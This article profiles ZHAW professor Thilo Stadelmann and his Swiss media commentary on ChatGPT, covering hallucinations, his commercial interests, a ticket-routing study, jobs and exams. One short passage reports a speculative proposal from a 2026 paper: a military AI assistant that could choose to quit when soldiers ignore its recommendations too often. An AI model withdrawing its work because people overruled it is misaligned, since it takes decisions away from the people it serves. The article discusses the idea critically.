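# Thilo Stadelmann on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Swiss German-language media

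## Who Stadelmann is and where he has commented on ChatGPT

Thilo Stadelmann is professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, where he directs the Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Since early 2023, journalists in German-speaking Switzerland have turned to him, among others, to explain ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of examples to produce text, images, sound or video on request. Stadelmann has fairly consistently presented the technology as a powerful but limited tool that people should learn to use and have little reason to fear.

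According to his ZHAW staff profile, *Prof. Thilo Stadelmann, Dr. rer. nat*, Stadelmann studied computer science in Giessen from 2000 to 2004 and then worked for almost six years as a research assistant at the University of Marburg. His 2010 doctoral dissertation was on automatic speaker recognition, which means identifying who is speaking in a recording. He spent the next two and a half years at TWT GmbH Science & Innovation, where he worked on software for vehicle development and driver assistance. A conference paper he wrote with four colleagues during that time describes an assistance system that classifies sounds in real time to deal with driver distraction.

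ZHAW hired him as a senior lecturer in February 2013. He co-founded the university's Datalab that May, became professor of computer science in 2018, and took over the new Centre for Artificial Intelligence in April 2021. His own group works on pattern recognition. It trains neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values, to find patterns in images, sound and sensor data. It has trained them to read sheet music for a digital music stand, find vertebrae in CT scans and monitor injection moulding machines.

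Stadelmann therefore has first-hand expertise in neural networks, but for a long time it was mainly his colleagues who worked on language. The centre has a separate group for it, and he credits the ZHAW language specialist Mark Cieliebak for slides in one of his early ChatGPT talks. His more recent publications are closer to the topic and include a 2024 comparison of ways to run a private language model efficiently, a 2025 paper on the Transformer (the network design behind ChatGPT) and a 2026 survey of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. On his website, Stadelmann adds that he is "a follower of Jesus Christ". This is relevant because Christian media have interviewed him often and he draws on his worldview as well as on technology when he responds to extinction scenarios.

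### AlpineAI, SwissGPT and paid talks

Stadelmann has a commercial interest in generative AI as a founder and board member of AlpineAI AG, a company in Davos. ZHAW dates the role from July 2023 in his career history and from August 2023 in his disclosure of interests.

AlpineAI's product is SwissGPT, an assistant for companies and public bodies that works much like ChatGPT. In his disclosure, Stadelmann describes it as secure and "open source-based", and names public authorities and healthcare as its market. Open source means, roughly, that the software's developers let anyone run it. A company that builds on such software can keep its customers' data on computers it controls, whereas questions typed into ChatGPT go to OpenAI. This difference may determine whether staff at a hospital or cantonal office can use a chatbot at all.

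He also earns money as a speaker. The agency Premium Speakers has offered him for keynotes since May 2023, and Leading Minds' *Thilo Stadelmann* shows that a second agency also represents him. His topics range from the promise and limits of AI agents to "How not to fear AI". Premium Speakers advertises his wish to "reduce unfounded fears".

His public message suits these interests. Managers who fear AI less are more likely to buy SwissGPT, and conference organisers like to book hopeful speakers. This isn't evidence that he says anything he doesn't believe, and he is open about the company. In *Artificial intelligence*, a slide deck for an English-speaking audience, Stadelmann (2024) lists AlpineAI directly below his professorship.

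Stadelmann was also encouraging people to use ChatGPT before the firm officially started. In April 2023, three months before AlpineAI's official start, he gave a public talk in Meilen on Lake Zurich. The summary in his slides, *ChatGPT etc* (Stadelmann, 2023), ended with one word of advice, "Ausprobieren!" (try it out). Founders usually make plans before they start a company, however, so the earlier date doesn't rule out a commercial interest. From July 2023 onward, his interest in AlpineAI is relevant whenever he recommends that Swiss firms adopt generative AI, especially when he recommends a Swiss product.

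### The media record

Swiss media consulted Stadelmann on AI before ChatGPT existed. In October 2021, Sommerhalder (2021) interviewed him for the website Helveticcare in *Herr Stadelmann, werden einst Roboter unsere Alten pflegen?*, asking whether robots would one day care for the elderly. Such interviews were occasional until ChatGPT made them regular.

The best record of his media commentary is ZHAW's *Competence Center for Generative AI*, a web page with a dated list of press items featuring the university's experts from September 2022 to June 2024. Stadelmann first appears on 11 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and has 32 items by 19 June 2024. This total counts once a piece in the magazine Beobachter that ZHAW lists under two dates. Eight of the 32 date from before May 2023, and so from before both the speaking contract and AlpineAI.

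SRF, the public broadcaster for German-speaking Switzerland, had Stadelmann on four programmes: the evening news "Tagesschau", the news magazine "10 vor 10", the radio programme "Echo der Zeit" and the business show "Eco Talk". Four items come from the free newspaper 20 Minuten, and another four from the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) and its weekend titles. Other items come from the business papers Finanz und Wirtschaft and Handelszeitung, the Winterthur daily Der Landbote, the regional Schaffhauser Nachrichten and Berner Landbote, the trade titles Netzwoche and Hotel Revue, and the insurer Swiss Life. The table gives a selection, with the headlines in English.

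| Date | Outlet | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 Feb 2023 | NZZ Magazin | Microsoft can only win, Google can only lose |
| 13 Feb 2023 | Finanz und Wirtschaft | Suddenly useful: ChatGPT heralds tech revolution |
| 17 Feb 2023 | Schaffhauser Nachrichten | Will anyone still need us journalists? |
| 1 Mar 2023 | 20 Minuten | Universities want more oral exams because of AI cheating |
| 24 Mar 2023 | Swiss Life | All-rounder ChatGPT: how self-determined is AI? |
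| 31 Mar 2023 | SRF "Tagesschau" | Thousands of researchers demand a "pause for thought" on AI |
| 31 Mar 2023 | 20 Minuten | How dangerous will AI become for us? Three horror scenarios in a fact check |
| 19 Jul 2023 | SRF "Echo der Zeit" | The race for "real" data for AI is on |
| 23 Aug 2023 | Der Landbote | Swiss variant of ChatGPT to increase data security |
| 30 Aug 2023 | Netzwoche | How AlpineAI wants to make Switzerland an AI nation |
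| 2 Nov 2023 | Handelszeitung | Big Tech must go |
| 12 Nov 2023 | NZZ am Sonntag | Switzerland is becoming a secret AI hotspot |
| 22 Nov 2023 | SRF "10 vor 10" | OpenAI: dispute over the commercialisation of AI |
| 7 Feb 2024 | Berner Landbote | We will get used to no longer being able to trust anyone |
| 18 Apr 2024 | Hotel Revue | There is no Terminator |
| 3 Jun 2024 | SRF "Eco Talk" | Is artificial intelligence turning the economy upside down? |

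ZHAW's *Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann*, the German version of his profile, lists an often-cited but undated article from NZZ am Sonntag. Its headline describes a "Cambrian explosion" of artificial intelligence, a reference to the burst of new animal forms some 540 million years ago. No article with that title appears in the press list, which starts in September 2022. The article may well be older than ChatGPT, so it would be wrong to count it as commentary on the chatbot. ZHAW lists nothing from the Tages-Anzeiger, Zurich's other large daily.

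Headlines are a poor guide to what an interviewee thinks, because editors usually write them. "Big Tech must go" appeared four months after Stadelmann founded a competitor to Big Tech. The demand could be his, another guest's or the newspaper's.

His own words are easier to find in smaller outlets and in his talks. Livenet's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, published on a Swiss Christian news site on 3 December 2023, reports his conversation with the presenter Flo Wüthrich and quotes Stadelmann at length. The article is plainly sympathetic to him and raises no objections. Schlangenotto (2023), in *AI expert Prof. Dr. Thilo Stadelmann and the hype surrounding Artificial Intelligence*, provides English excerpts from his interviews with Swiss Life Select and the Christian television magazine "Fenster zum Sonntag". The excerpts were chosen for the website of Premium Speakers, an agency that sells his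 talks, so they are likely to be among his most quotable remarks.

In *Die Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz*, Stadelmann (2023) also addressed a congress of Christian executives in Berlin in April 2023. He defined AI as using a computer to produce behaviour that looks intelligent, which leaves open whether any intelligence produces the behaviour. In *How not to fear AI*, Stadelmann (2025) called the Berlin appearance the "kick-off" for his work on unwarranted fears. That work led to a talk at TEDxZHAW, a local TED-style event. He estimated that he had put more than ten times as much effort into this talk as into any earlier one.

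ZHAW (2025) presented the talk on its blog in June. Albisser summarised it in German in *Warum man KI nicht fürchten muss*, for the trade magazine Technik und Wissen, and credited Stadelmann as the source of the text. The summary is therefore close to what he wanted to say, but it is not an independent check on his claims.

### How a language model writes an answer

Nearly all of this commentary concerns programs like ChatGPT, which run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. When a user types a question, the program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the", "moon" gets a very high probability. The program picks a token, usually through a random draw that favours the more likely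 ones, and adds it to the text. It then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Nothing in that loop checks whether the sentence is true. During training, developers adjust the network until it gives high probabilities to the words that came next in the training texts. On well-documented subjects, the most likely continuation is usually true. Where the texts contain little on a subject, or where two facts share much of their vocabulary, a false continuation can get an equally high probability, and the program writes it in the same assured tone. Such false statements are usually called hallucinations. In the excerpts that Schlangenotto published, Stadelmann says the chatbot cannot tell things it makes up from things that exist "because it has no concept of them". Newer chatbots can search the web before they answer, which helps, but they still compose the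 answer token by token.

Stadelmann's slides from Meilen include a conversation in German that began with the question of what Neil Armstrong did on the moon. ChatGPT answered correctly that Armstrong was the first person to walk there, and on request added that he commanded the Apollo 11 mission. Asked who else was with him, it named Buzz Aldrin and incorrectly wrote that the two formed the crew, which had three members. Asked whether anyone else took part, it named Michael Collins and called him the "Kommandant" (commander) of the spacecraft. Collins was the pilot of the command module, and the commander was Armstrong, as ChatGPT had written a few lines earlier.

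The second mistake shows how next-word prediction can go wrong. Texts about Collins often contain the words "command module", so a word like "commander" is likely to appear near his name, and that may be enough to explain the error. In the same conversation, the user asked for the address of a website claiming that NASA faked the landings, and ChatGPT declined and recommended credible sources. Next-word prediction on raw text would not reliably produce that response. OpenAI had trained the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which shapes what the program will and won't write, but this did not prevent the mistake about Collins. The text of the slides doesn't mention either error, though Stadelmann may have pointed them out aloud. Someone who knows the Apollo programme would notice them at once, but someone who had asked in order to find out who Collins was would have had no reason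 to doubt the answer.

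## What he says ChatGPT can and cannot do

Stadelmann thinks mistakes like the one about Michael Collins are to be expected from a program that has learned which words tend to go together. In the interviews that Schlangenotto excerpted in 2023, Stadelmann still called ChatGPT "incredibly useful" and "a kind of sparring partner", provided that the user knows enough to catch its errors. He thinks such systems can do better than people when averaged over many answers. But they do so by imitating intelligent behaviour without understanding anything, and in his view this leaves limits that bigger models won't remove.

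Stadelmann attributes the excitement over ChatGPT to its usefulness. In February 2023 he wrote an article for Finanz und Wirtschaft with Pascal Kaufmann and Benjamin Grewe, whose headline announced a tech revolution. In his 2025 German book chapter, *Wegweiser Künstliche Intelligenz*, he cites that article for a narrower term, "Nützlichkeitsrevolution" (utility revolution). He points out that the underlying technology dates from 2017, but that ChatGPT let anyone see a use for it within five minutes.

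### Plausibility and truth

His full argument, in the same chapter, starts from the definition he gave in Berlin, that AI only has to produce behaviour that looks intelligent. The field has no unified theory of intelligence and doesn't try to simulate the biology behind the behaviour. Its toolbox contains two kinds of methods. The first kind applies logic to facts and rules, and includes the fast search through sequences of moves that helped IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The second is machine learning, which engineers use when nobody can write down the rules but examples are easy to collect.

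His standard example is telling dogs from cats. Suppose two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each photo, so that every photo is a point on a graph, with the dogs clustered in one area and the cats in another. Training adjusts the slope m and intercept b of a straight line, x₂ = m·x₁ + b, until as many dogs as possible lie above it and as many cats as possible below. The program then classifies a new photo by checking which side of the line its point is on. A neural network works on the same principle, but its boundary can bend almost arbitrarily. In a language model, the trained function gives the probability of the next token given the previous ones, p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …).

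Stadelmann infers from this that whatever wasn't in the data isn't in the model, and that calling something plausible is not the same as calling it true. A model can therefore do better than people on average and still be completely wrong in any single case.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates the point with a curve fitted to eleven points near the parabola y = x². Where the points lie close together, the curve almost matches the parabola. In a wide gap between two points, there are no data to constrain it, and a flexible curve may zigzag wildly. The curve still gives a number for every x, and the unreliable numbers look no different from the reliable ones.

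They also work through an example from factory inspection. A system judges single images with 95% accuracy, and some items need 30 images. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. They conclude that users should expect a wrong verdict every time, but by their own figure about one item in five would still be judged correctly. A human inspector who misjudged one image in twenty would do just as badly. At 99.9% accuracy per image, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 3%. The risk depends on how often the system errs, and knowing that it is statistical isn't enough to work out how low that rate can go.

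### The surgeon riddle

In his TEDxZHAW talk, Stadelmann described testing a leading "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. He gave it a question in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son, and asked who the surgeon is to the boy. Although the question contains the answer, the model computed for ten seconds and replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother, adding that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men.

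That explanation fits a different riddle. In the familiar version, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the mother, and many people fail to think of her. Variations of this riddle are all over the web, and Stadelmann argues that the model had learned from them to treat any male answer to such a question as extremely improbable. In Albisser's German summary, the wrong answer is "die Mutter des Jungen", and GPT-4 comes up soon afterwards as an example of a language model. Stadelmann's script doesn't name the model that failed. It was probably not GPT-4, which was not a reasoning model.

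The riddle does show that a familiar pattern can override a plain statement in the text, and that the model may then defend its mistake fluently. This could be dangerous elsewhere. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a military system that correctly recognises a site's resemblance to hostile sites in earlier conflicts and so marks it as a likely target, missing that civilians have since started to use it for logistics.

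It is less clear that the riddle shows a difference between machines and people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people say "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and do not infer from it that people have no concept of truth. One wrong answer from one unnamed model is also weak evidence of how often models fail in this way.

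Stadelmann partly anticipated this objection. He said in the talk that examples "come and go", but that limitations of this kind would remain in "GPT 5, 6, 7". A later model could solve the riddle without refuting this prediction, because he could say that only the example had gone. A fairer test would give both models and people a large set of altered riddles written after the models' training had ended.

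Stadelmann has better evidence from his own field, in a footnote added to *A guide to AI*, the English version of the chapter. In 2009 he and a colleague predicted that moderately better machine learning would make voice-recognition programs more human-like, and in 2018 he and others claimed that it had. The hope was that networks would learn features of longer stretches of speech, such as rhythm. A study he co-wrote in 2024 found that the networks had "cheated". They could in principle have learned such features, but training had led them to an easier way of getting the right answer. This systematic study overturned a result of his own and shows that good answers don't prove a human-like method. It also shows that a program can give good answers without such a method, which is less convenient for his argument.

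### The DJ and the musician

Albisser's summary follows the riddle with the remark that language models remain "stochastische Papageien". This critical term, "stochastic parrots" in English, comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and implies that the models recombine learned word patterns without understanding them. The phrase isn't in Stadelmann's script, and his own comparison is kinder.

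In the talk, he said that AI relates to human intelligence as a DJ relates to a musician. A DJ imitates some aspects of making music very well, but works by mixing musicians' recordings, so certain genres, techniques and settings remain out of reach. AI similarly interpolates between "pre-recorded behaviour samples". In the 2026 paper, Stadelmann and colleagues added that a DJ can produce only what can be mixed from existing recordings, and so could never have created grunge or nu metal.

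Music history provides some evidence against this argument. Hip-hop grew out of parties in the Bronx in the 1970s, where DJs repeated the drum breaks from funk records, and house music also came from DJs, in the clubs of Chicago. Several nu metal bands had a DJ in the line-up. Stadelmann could reply that these DJs were people, who could hear what they had made and keep what was good. That would be a better argument, but he would be conceding that recombination can produce something new, and the dispute would then be about who, or what, does the selecting. In programming and mathematics, other software can do part of the selecting by running tests or checking proofs.

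The comparison shows that two very different processes can produce similar results, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. It doesn't show where the limits are. The 2026 paper makes the sweeping claim that models are good at what people designed and tested them for and "bad for almost any others".

In the chapter, Stadelmann wrote that ChatGPT could not replace any of the systems his centre and its partners had built to divide newspaper pages into articles or monitor intensive care patients. In the English version he added "so far".

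### A tool without consciousness

Stadelmann's comments on consciousness are mostly about what AI is for. Schlangenotto quotes him describing AI as "not designed to develop a consciousness itself, but to be a helpful tool". He told "Fenster zum Sonntag" that if people are building tools, the question of machine consciousness doesn't arise for him for the time being. In his view, self-awareness would even get in the way. He would prefer AI to be aware of people, so that it could find out what they want and what would be good for them.

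This is a sensible reason to leave consciousness out of a discussion about how to use ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence that no AI system could be conscious. A system can have properties its designers didn't intend, as ChatGPT's hallucinations show. A system can also be capable without being conscious, as Deep Blue showed in chess. Schlangenotto also quotes Stadelmann as saying that AI developed to serve humans "can become arbitrarily intelligent", which is hard to reconcile with the fundamental limits he has stressed since.

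He would like to replace the word "artificial" too. He writes in the chapter that the field's founders chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s to attract money for what were really "complex computer applications". In the talk he suggested "extended intelligence" instead, because "extending our own human capabilities is all AI can do", and cited a 2023 paper he wrote with Jan Segessenmann, Andrew Davison and Oliver Dürr. In the chapter he compares AI to glasses, which help the person wearing them but are fairly worthless in a pocket.

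The name suited the ChatGPT of early 2023, which did nothing between one question and the next, but it fits less well the longer a system works unattended. It describes how people use the technology and doesn't follow from the mathematics of next-token prediction, which can also run in a loop. Stadelmann forecast in the chapter that AI systems would be as useful as capable personal assistants within five years, because they would prompt themselves for a while before reporting back to a person. He added that this would not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across the board. Premium Speakers now offers a talk by him on the "promise and limits" of such agents.

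The name fits even less well in the 2026 paper. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine, in a passage they call speculative, an AI assistant that trains with a small team of soldiers until each side knows the other's weaknesses. They suggest the soldiers might be readier to follow its ethical recommendations if this "digital comrade" could choose to disintegrate when ignored too often. They ask readers to take such language figuratively, but an assistant that can choose to quit is still unlike a pair of glasses.

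### Ability without understanding

On the opposing view, a system may do expert work without understanding it as people do, so a lack of understanding sets no clear limit on what the system can achieve. Stadelmann partly agrees, granting that AI can outperform people on average. The two sides disagree about work that calls for something new and about whether a model can recognise when it doesn't know.

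Stadelmann's argument about new work rests on the claim that whatever wasn't in the training data isn't in the model. This is hard to dispute for facts. A model has to look up a person's date of birth if its training texts never mention that person, however well it writes.

The claim is weaker for methods. Mathematicians also build on known techniques, and a proof can be new even if every technique in it is old. So a model that has learned the techniques may combine them in a way that appears nowhere in its training texts. Calling this interpolation does little to show what the model's limits are.

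Mathematics also has programs that can check the result. One of them, Lean, uses formal logic to test every step of a proof, which puts it in the first compartment of Stadelmann's toolbox. A language model that has learned only plausibility can propose a step, and Lean can reject it if it doesn't follow. In the 2026 paper, Stadelmann and colleagues wrote that the combination of the two approaches was still in its infancy. They also advised anyone who can verify a result independently to do so. For a formal proof, software can now do much of that checking.

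His argument is easier to accept where no such checker exists. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an anomaly detection system that flags sharp departures from what it has learned to treat as normal. It misses a slow shift in movements or communications that might worry an experienced analyst, and nothing in its output alerts anyone to the omission. They invented the example, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it does.

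The 2026 paper warns that an AI system will report any result "with optimistic confidence", but it also lists ways to make a system indicate when it is uncertain. For example, developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, or adjust a model's confidence scores until they match how often it is right.

Stadelmann and colleagues object that such techniques often need extra computing power and expertise, that many commercial systems lack them, and that models can still "fail confidently in unexpected ways". This may all be true, but it implies that some systems are more overconfident than others. A system that signals doubt before most of its errors is much safer than one that never does, and a buyer can't tell from the theory which kind they are getting.

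Stadelmann has given different answers on whether the problem is permanent. In the talk he said that AI research had no principles other than machine learning at scale, "Not now and not at the horizon of research". In the chapter, written earlier, he thought methods inspired by neuroscience could conceivably give machines a better grasp of cause and effect and a kind of common sense. His group is working on this, and his website lists a March 2026 paper on a network design of that type. His case is stronger for current methods than for machines in general.

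Stadelmann's thesis is worth testing if it predicts that models will make confident errors where the data are thin or a familiar pattern misleads them, and that these errors will look strange to people. The weaker claim that any given answer may be wrong is true of every model on the market and every human expert, and his argument about training data doesn't support the stronger claim that models can never produce anything new. How often current models make such confident errors, for instance on freshly altered riddles, has to be measured. The errors do the most harm where no program can check the answer. Lean can check a mathematical proof, for example, but a user who doesn't know who commanded Apollo 11 still has to look it up.

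## His advice on work, education and business

Stadelmann's practical advice takes this weakness into account. In an interview with the financial advisory firm Swiss Life Select, he compared ChatGPT to a "sparring partner". It can supply ideas and objections, but the user has to judge them. In the excerpts that Schlangenotto published, he warned that people who ask it about something they know nothing about "can get quite carried away".

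His own habits mostly fit this description. In Jesus.ch's *Die Chance für Christen ist so gross wie lange nicht mehr*, an August 2025 interview from SEA Fokus, the magazine of the Swiss Evangelical Alliance, he says he uses generative AI to brainstorm, shorten texts and find titles for research papers, but hardly ever adopts a suggestion word for word. He also tried standard replies to e-mails but found them unsatisfactory, because using his own words matters to him when he signs a message.

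A professor can judge a title at a glance, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of his time. The advice is harder to follow for beginners, who have the most to learn from such a tool but are unlikely to notice its mistakes. Stadelmann doesn't always follow it either. He told Livenet that he had used Microsoft's translation software on his phone to follow a church service he otherwise wouldn't have understood at all. He couldn't check the translation, but an error in a sermon rarely does much harm, while the same error in a medical consultation might. How much harm a mistake could do seems as important as whether the user could spot it.

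He also recommends AI for paperwork in healthcare. He thinks its prose is mediocre and will remain so, but a nurse's notes only need to record soberly what was done. That is reasonable as far as style goes, but he says in the same interview that anything the software writes may be wrong. Somebody therefore still has to check the notes, which takes up some of the time saved.

### Advice to firms

In his 2025 book chapter, Stadelmann tells firms to start with the lucrative problems each department has not yet solved. They should then find out whether AI could solve them, by trying it or asking specialists. Firms without ideas can consult a list of 100 uses in Harvard Business Review. He advises firms to repeat their trials periodically, because a tool that isn't good enough today may be a quarter later.

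He says staff must not disclose internal information in what they type, even during trials. As a rough rule, he recommends using only paid versions at work, because their terms usually restrict how the provider can reuse customers' text. A firm that wants more control can run a model on its own computers or hire a specialist company, and he names his own firm, AlpineAI, as an example. The chapter's first page lists his affiliation, but he doesn't repeat it beside the recommendation.

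He expects projects that need new research to take one or two years of joint development. If existing methods are enough, he writes, a project can produce results within weeks or months, with three-digit returns on investment. His source for the returns is a LinkedIn post by Dorian Selz, who heads an AI software company, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer can expect.

Andreas Müller, then chief executive of the Schaffhausen industrial group Georg Fischer (GF), asked Stadelmann how leaders should prepare their staff for AI. In *Navigating the AI wave*, an article in GF's employee magazine, Müller (2024) reports that Stadelmann recommended an atmosphere of trust in which people can experiment, along with training, access to tools, open communication and "a strong moral compass". This advice is sensible but would apply to almost any new technology. Müller's own examples are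 more concrete. One is an AI system that controls indoor climate to improve comfort and save energy, and a firm can check the energy savings on its electricity bill.

### Sorting 12,000 support tickets

*From POC to production* (Tuggener, Spalinger and Stadelmann, 2026) describes a project that follows the advice to start from a business problem. A POC, or proof of concept, is a trial version that shows an idea can work. An organisation serving business customers in banking wanted software to send each support request to the right unit. The researchers had about 12,000 old requests, or tickets, and trained their models on 80% of them and tested them on the rest. The tickets fell into 78 categories. The largest category had more than 1,400 tickets, and about half of the categories had fewer than 100.

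They began with two language models that classify text rather than write it. The better one classified 75.9% of the test tickets correctly after roughly 12 hours of training on graphics processors. Further tests showed that it was overconfident and missed obvious clues. For example, "pain" is the name of a family of payment messages in banking, and a simple search for the word identifies payment tickets almost perfectly. The model classified only 88% of those tickets correctly.

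The researchers then tried a much older method called TF–IDF, which represents a ticket by the short strings of characters it contains, in this case three to five characters long. In its basic form, the weight of a string is

tf × log(N / df),

where tf is the number of times the string occurs in the ticket, N is the number of tickets and df is the number of tickets containing the string. A string like "pain" gets a high weight because few tickets contain it, while the strings in a standard greeting get low ones. A support vector machine then separates the categories, much as the straight line separated dogs from cats, but with a dimension for every string. It reached 78.1% after 17 seconds of training on an ordinary processor.

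The simple classifier's first choice was often wrong, but the right category was among its top five for 92.5% of the tickets. The researchers therefore added three candidates from another simple classifier to those five and trained a model to re-rank them, which raised the accuracy to 79.6%.

The researchers used generative AI only in a supporting role. When GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, stripped greetings and other clutter from the tickets, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.2%, apparently because this also removed useful information. Accuracy reached 79.0% when the support vector machine received both the original and the cleaned text.

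They also measured whether the system's confidence was justified. If tickets with a stated confidence of 95% really do go to the right place 95% of the time, the organisation can automate those and leave the doubtful ones to staff. To calculate the expected calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into groups Bₘ with similar confidence and computed

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|,

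where N is now the number of test tickets. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. The gap was 34 percentage points for the support vector machine alone and 3.6 points for the final system. Tuggener and colleagues write that it "knows what it does not know", which is a more hopeful verdict than Stadelmann's warning elsewhere that AI systems report everything with "optimistic confidence".

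Accuracy was 78.0% on about 2,000 tickets from the following six months. With samples of this size, a drop of 1.6 points could be chance. The paper gives no comparable figures for the language models that the researchers rejected partly for handling such changes badly.

If the organisation automated everything, about 204 of every 1,000 tickets would still go to the wrong unit. The paper doesn't report how often staff misroute tickets by hand, so readers can't judge whether that is good, and it doesn't estimate the money saved. The rule for deciding which tickets to automate is still future work. Two of the three authors work at RWAI AG, a company in Winterthur, and nobody else can repeat the tests because the data are confidential. Still, the case supports Stadelmann's advice to look beyond generative AI, because the simple method was slightly more accurate than the language models here and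 staff can retrain it within minutes.

### What happens to the jobs

Stadelmann is optimistic about what people will do when AI takes over tasks such as sorting tickets. He thinks people are made to do things together, and Livenet reported in December 2023 that he hoped AI would lead to fewer pointless "bullshit jobs" and more people in care, teaching and other work that strengthens social life.

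The term "bullshit jobs" comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, whose argument casts doubt on this hope. He pointed out that earlier automation should already have shortened the working week drastically, but that employers had created pointless office jobs instead. If nobody needs a job's output, making that output cheaper may not abolish the job. Automation also doesn't fund new posts in care and teaching, which in Switzerland depend largely on what cantons, communes and health insurers are willing to spend.

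Livenet's article also credits a "Harvard-Studie" with the claim that AI doesn't replace human jobs, but people who use AI replace the jobs of people who don't. This was most probably a remark rather than a research finding. Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, said almost exactly the same thing in an interview with Harvard Business Review in August 2023. The American radiologist Curtis Langlotz had made the same prediction about his own profession years earlier.

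The line is less comforting than it sounds, because it implies that some people will lose their jobs. It is good advice for someone whose colleagues haven't yet learned to use AI. Once they all have, knowing how to use it is no longer an advantage, and the number of jobs depends on how much work there is to do.

Stadelmann makes a better argument in the chapter, that AI automates individual tasks and not whole jobs. Years ago, people predicted the decline of radiology because computers had become very good at reading X-rays. Some places now have too few radiologists, since reading images is only part of their job. In a similar example from his own university, ZHAW's *AI and the great rethink* (2025), two lecturers in language professions say that machines now translate faster than people, and that translators have moved towards organising translations and supplying cultural context. They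 don't say how many translators are still needed.

People worry about that number, and the distinction between tasks and jobs doesn't determine it. Suppose 30 employees each spend a third of their time sorting tickets, and software takes over all of that work. The employer can give everyone more time for customers or handle the same volume with 20 people. In both cases AI has automated a task, not a job. The employer decides which to do, and may keep the savings unless competitors, customers or staff can claim a share.

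Stadelmann told GF's employees, through Müller, that the discussion "was never about whether AI should replace people". Müller had just said that many people were worried about that, though he did not expect large-scale job losses. In the 2025 interview with Jesus.ch, Stadelmann argued that such fears wrongly assume AI can do everything people do. He asked readers to imagine how limited they would be if all they knew of the world came from texts on the internet. But an employer can cut jobs once AI does enough of the work for a smaller team to manage the rest.

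Layoff figures are only a rough guide to how often AI causes job cuts. The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts cuts that employers attribute to AI, but a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the reason.

Such a count also leaves out people companies never hired, which matters most for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI. They found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations since generative AI came into wide use, while employment of older workers in them held steady or grew. In Switzerland, the KOF institute at ETH Zurich reported in autumn 2025 that unemployment had risen faster in highly exposed occupations than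 in others since ChatGPT's release. Neither result proves that AI was the cause. Software firms, for example, had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

If entry-level jobs do disappear first, that is a problem for Stadelmann's advice as well as for young people. Radiologists and programmers learn to recognise wrong answers partly by doing simple work under supervision. A firm that gives all its simple work to software may later lack people who can check the software's output.

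### Schools, universities and exams

His earliest known appearance on AI after ChatGPT's release was at a conference of Swiss universities of applied sciences and teacher training in Lucerne on 20 and 21 January 2023. According to the chapter's bibliography, his topic was AI as an opportunity for the applied sciences in the competition between universities. His published remarks on teaching are brief and mostly in the chapter.

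Stadelmann welcomes AI in education as a better tool but wants pupils to learn the basic skills without it. He thinks they should still do arithmetic, even though they have calculators, because it gives them a feel for quantities, and still write, because writing trains thinking. He considers language even more important now that people use it to operate computers. He also wants everyone to understand the technology well enough not to mistake each new breakthrough for magic. In September 2026 he offered new ZHAW students a voluntary three-hour introduction to AI. The programme, ZHAW's *KI-Einführung mit Prof. Thilo Stadelmann* (2026), lists the topics as what AI can do, where its limits are and how it can help students study.

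In his one sentence of advice on exams, he writes that oral assessment is better because it is increasingly difficult to tell fakes from people's own work. He seems fairly relaxed about cheating in general and told Müller that people had been cheating in schools "since forever".

Swiss universities mostly rely on trust. SRF's *Schweizer Hochschulen*, a June 2026 survey of 31 institutions, found that all of them allow AI in principle and require students to declare how they used it. At least 11 use detection software, though they call it only partly reliable. SRF describes that number as very few, but it is more than a third of the institutions surveyed. Others reject detectors because a false alarm could lower an honest student's marks. Fehlmann (2026) reported in *Schweizer Hochschulen prüfen kaum auf KI-Plagiate*, for the news site Watson, that many universities prefer other means.

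Universities have officially recorded few cases of unauthorised AI use. ZHAW, which has more than 10,000 students, recorded 17 in two years, and ETH Zurich records a low single-digit number a year. SRF points out that universities won't find many cases if they hardly look for them. Bern University of Applied Sciences deliberately keeps no separate count, because it regards AI use as a question of competence and not, in principle, as fraud.

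Supervised written exams aren't safe from AI cheating either. In the blog post *KI-Betrug bei Prüfungen*, Wampfler (2026), a teacher at a Swiss secondary school, reports that pupils use second phones and smartwatches to have AI solve the questions, and that every school with regular exams is affected. He gives no figures, but describes honest pupils who resent being compared with the cheats and demand action.

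Oral exams therefore look attractive, but giving 200 students twenty minutes each with two examiners takes about 133 working hours. Zimmermann (2025), in slides from the Zurich University of Teacher Education, also argues that if universities retreat to paper, pencil and oral exams to exclude AI, they encourage students to cram and then forget, and don't prepare them for jobs in which they will use AI. Students crammed long before ChatGPT, though, and an examiner who asks follow-up questions can often expose it.

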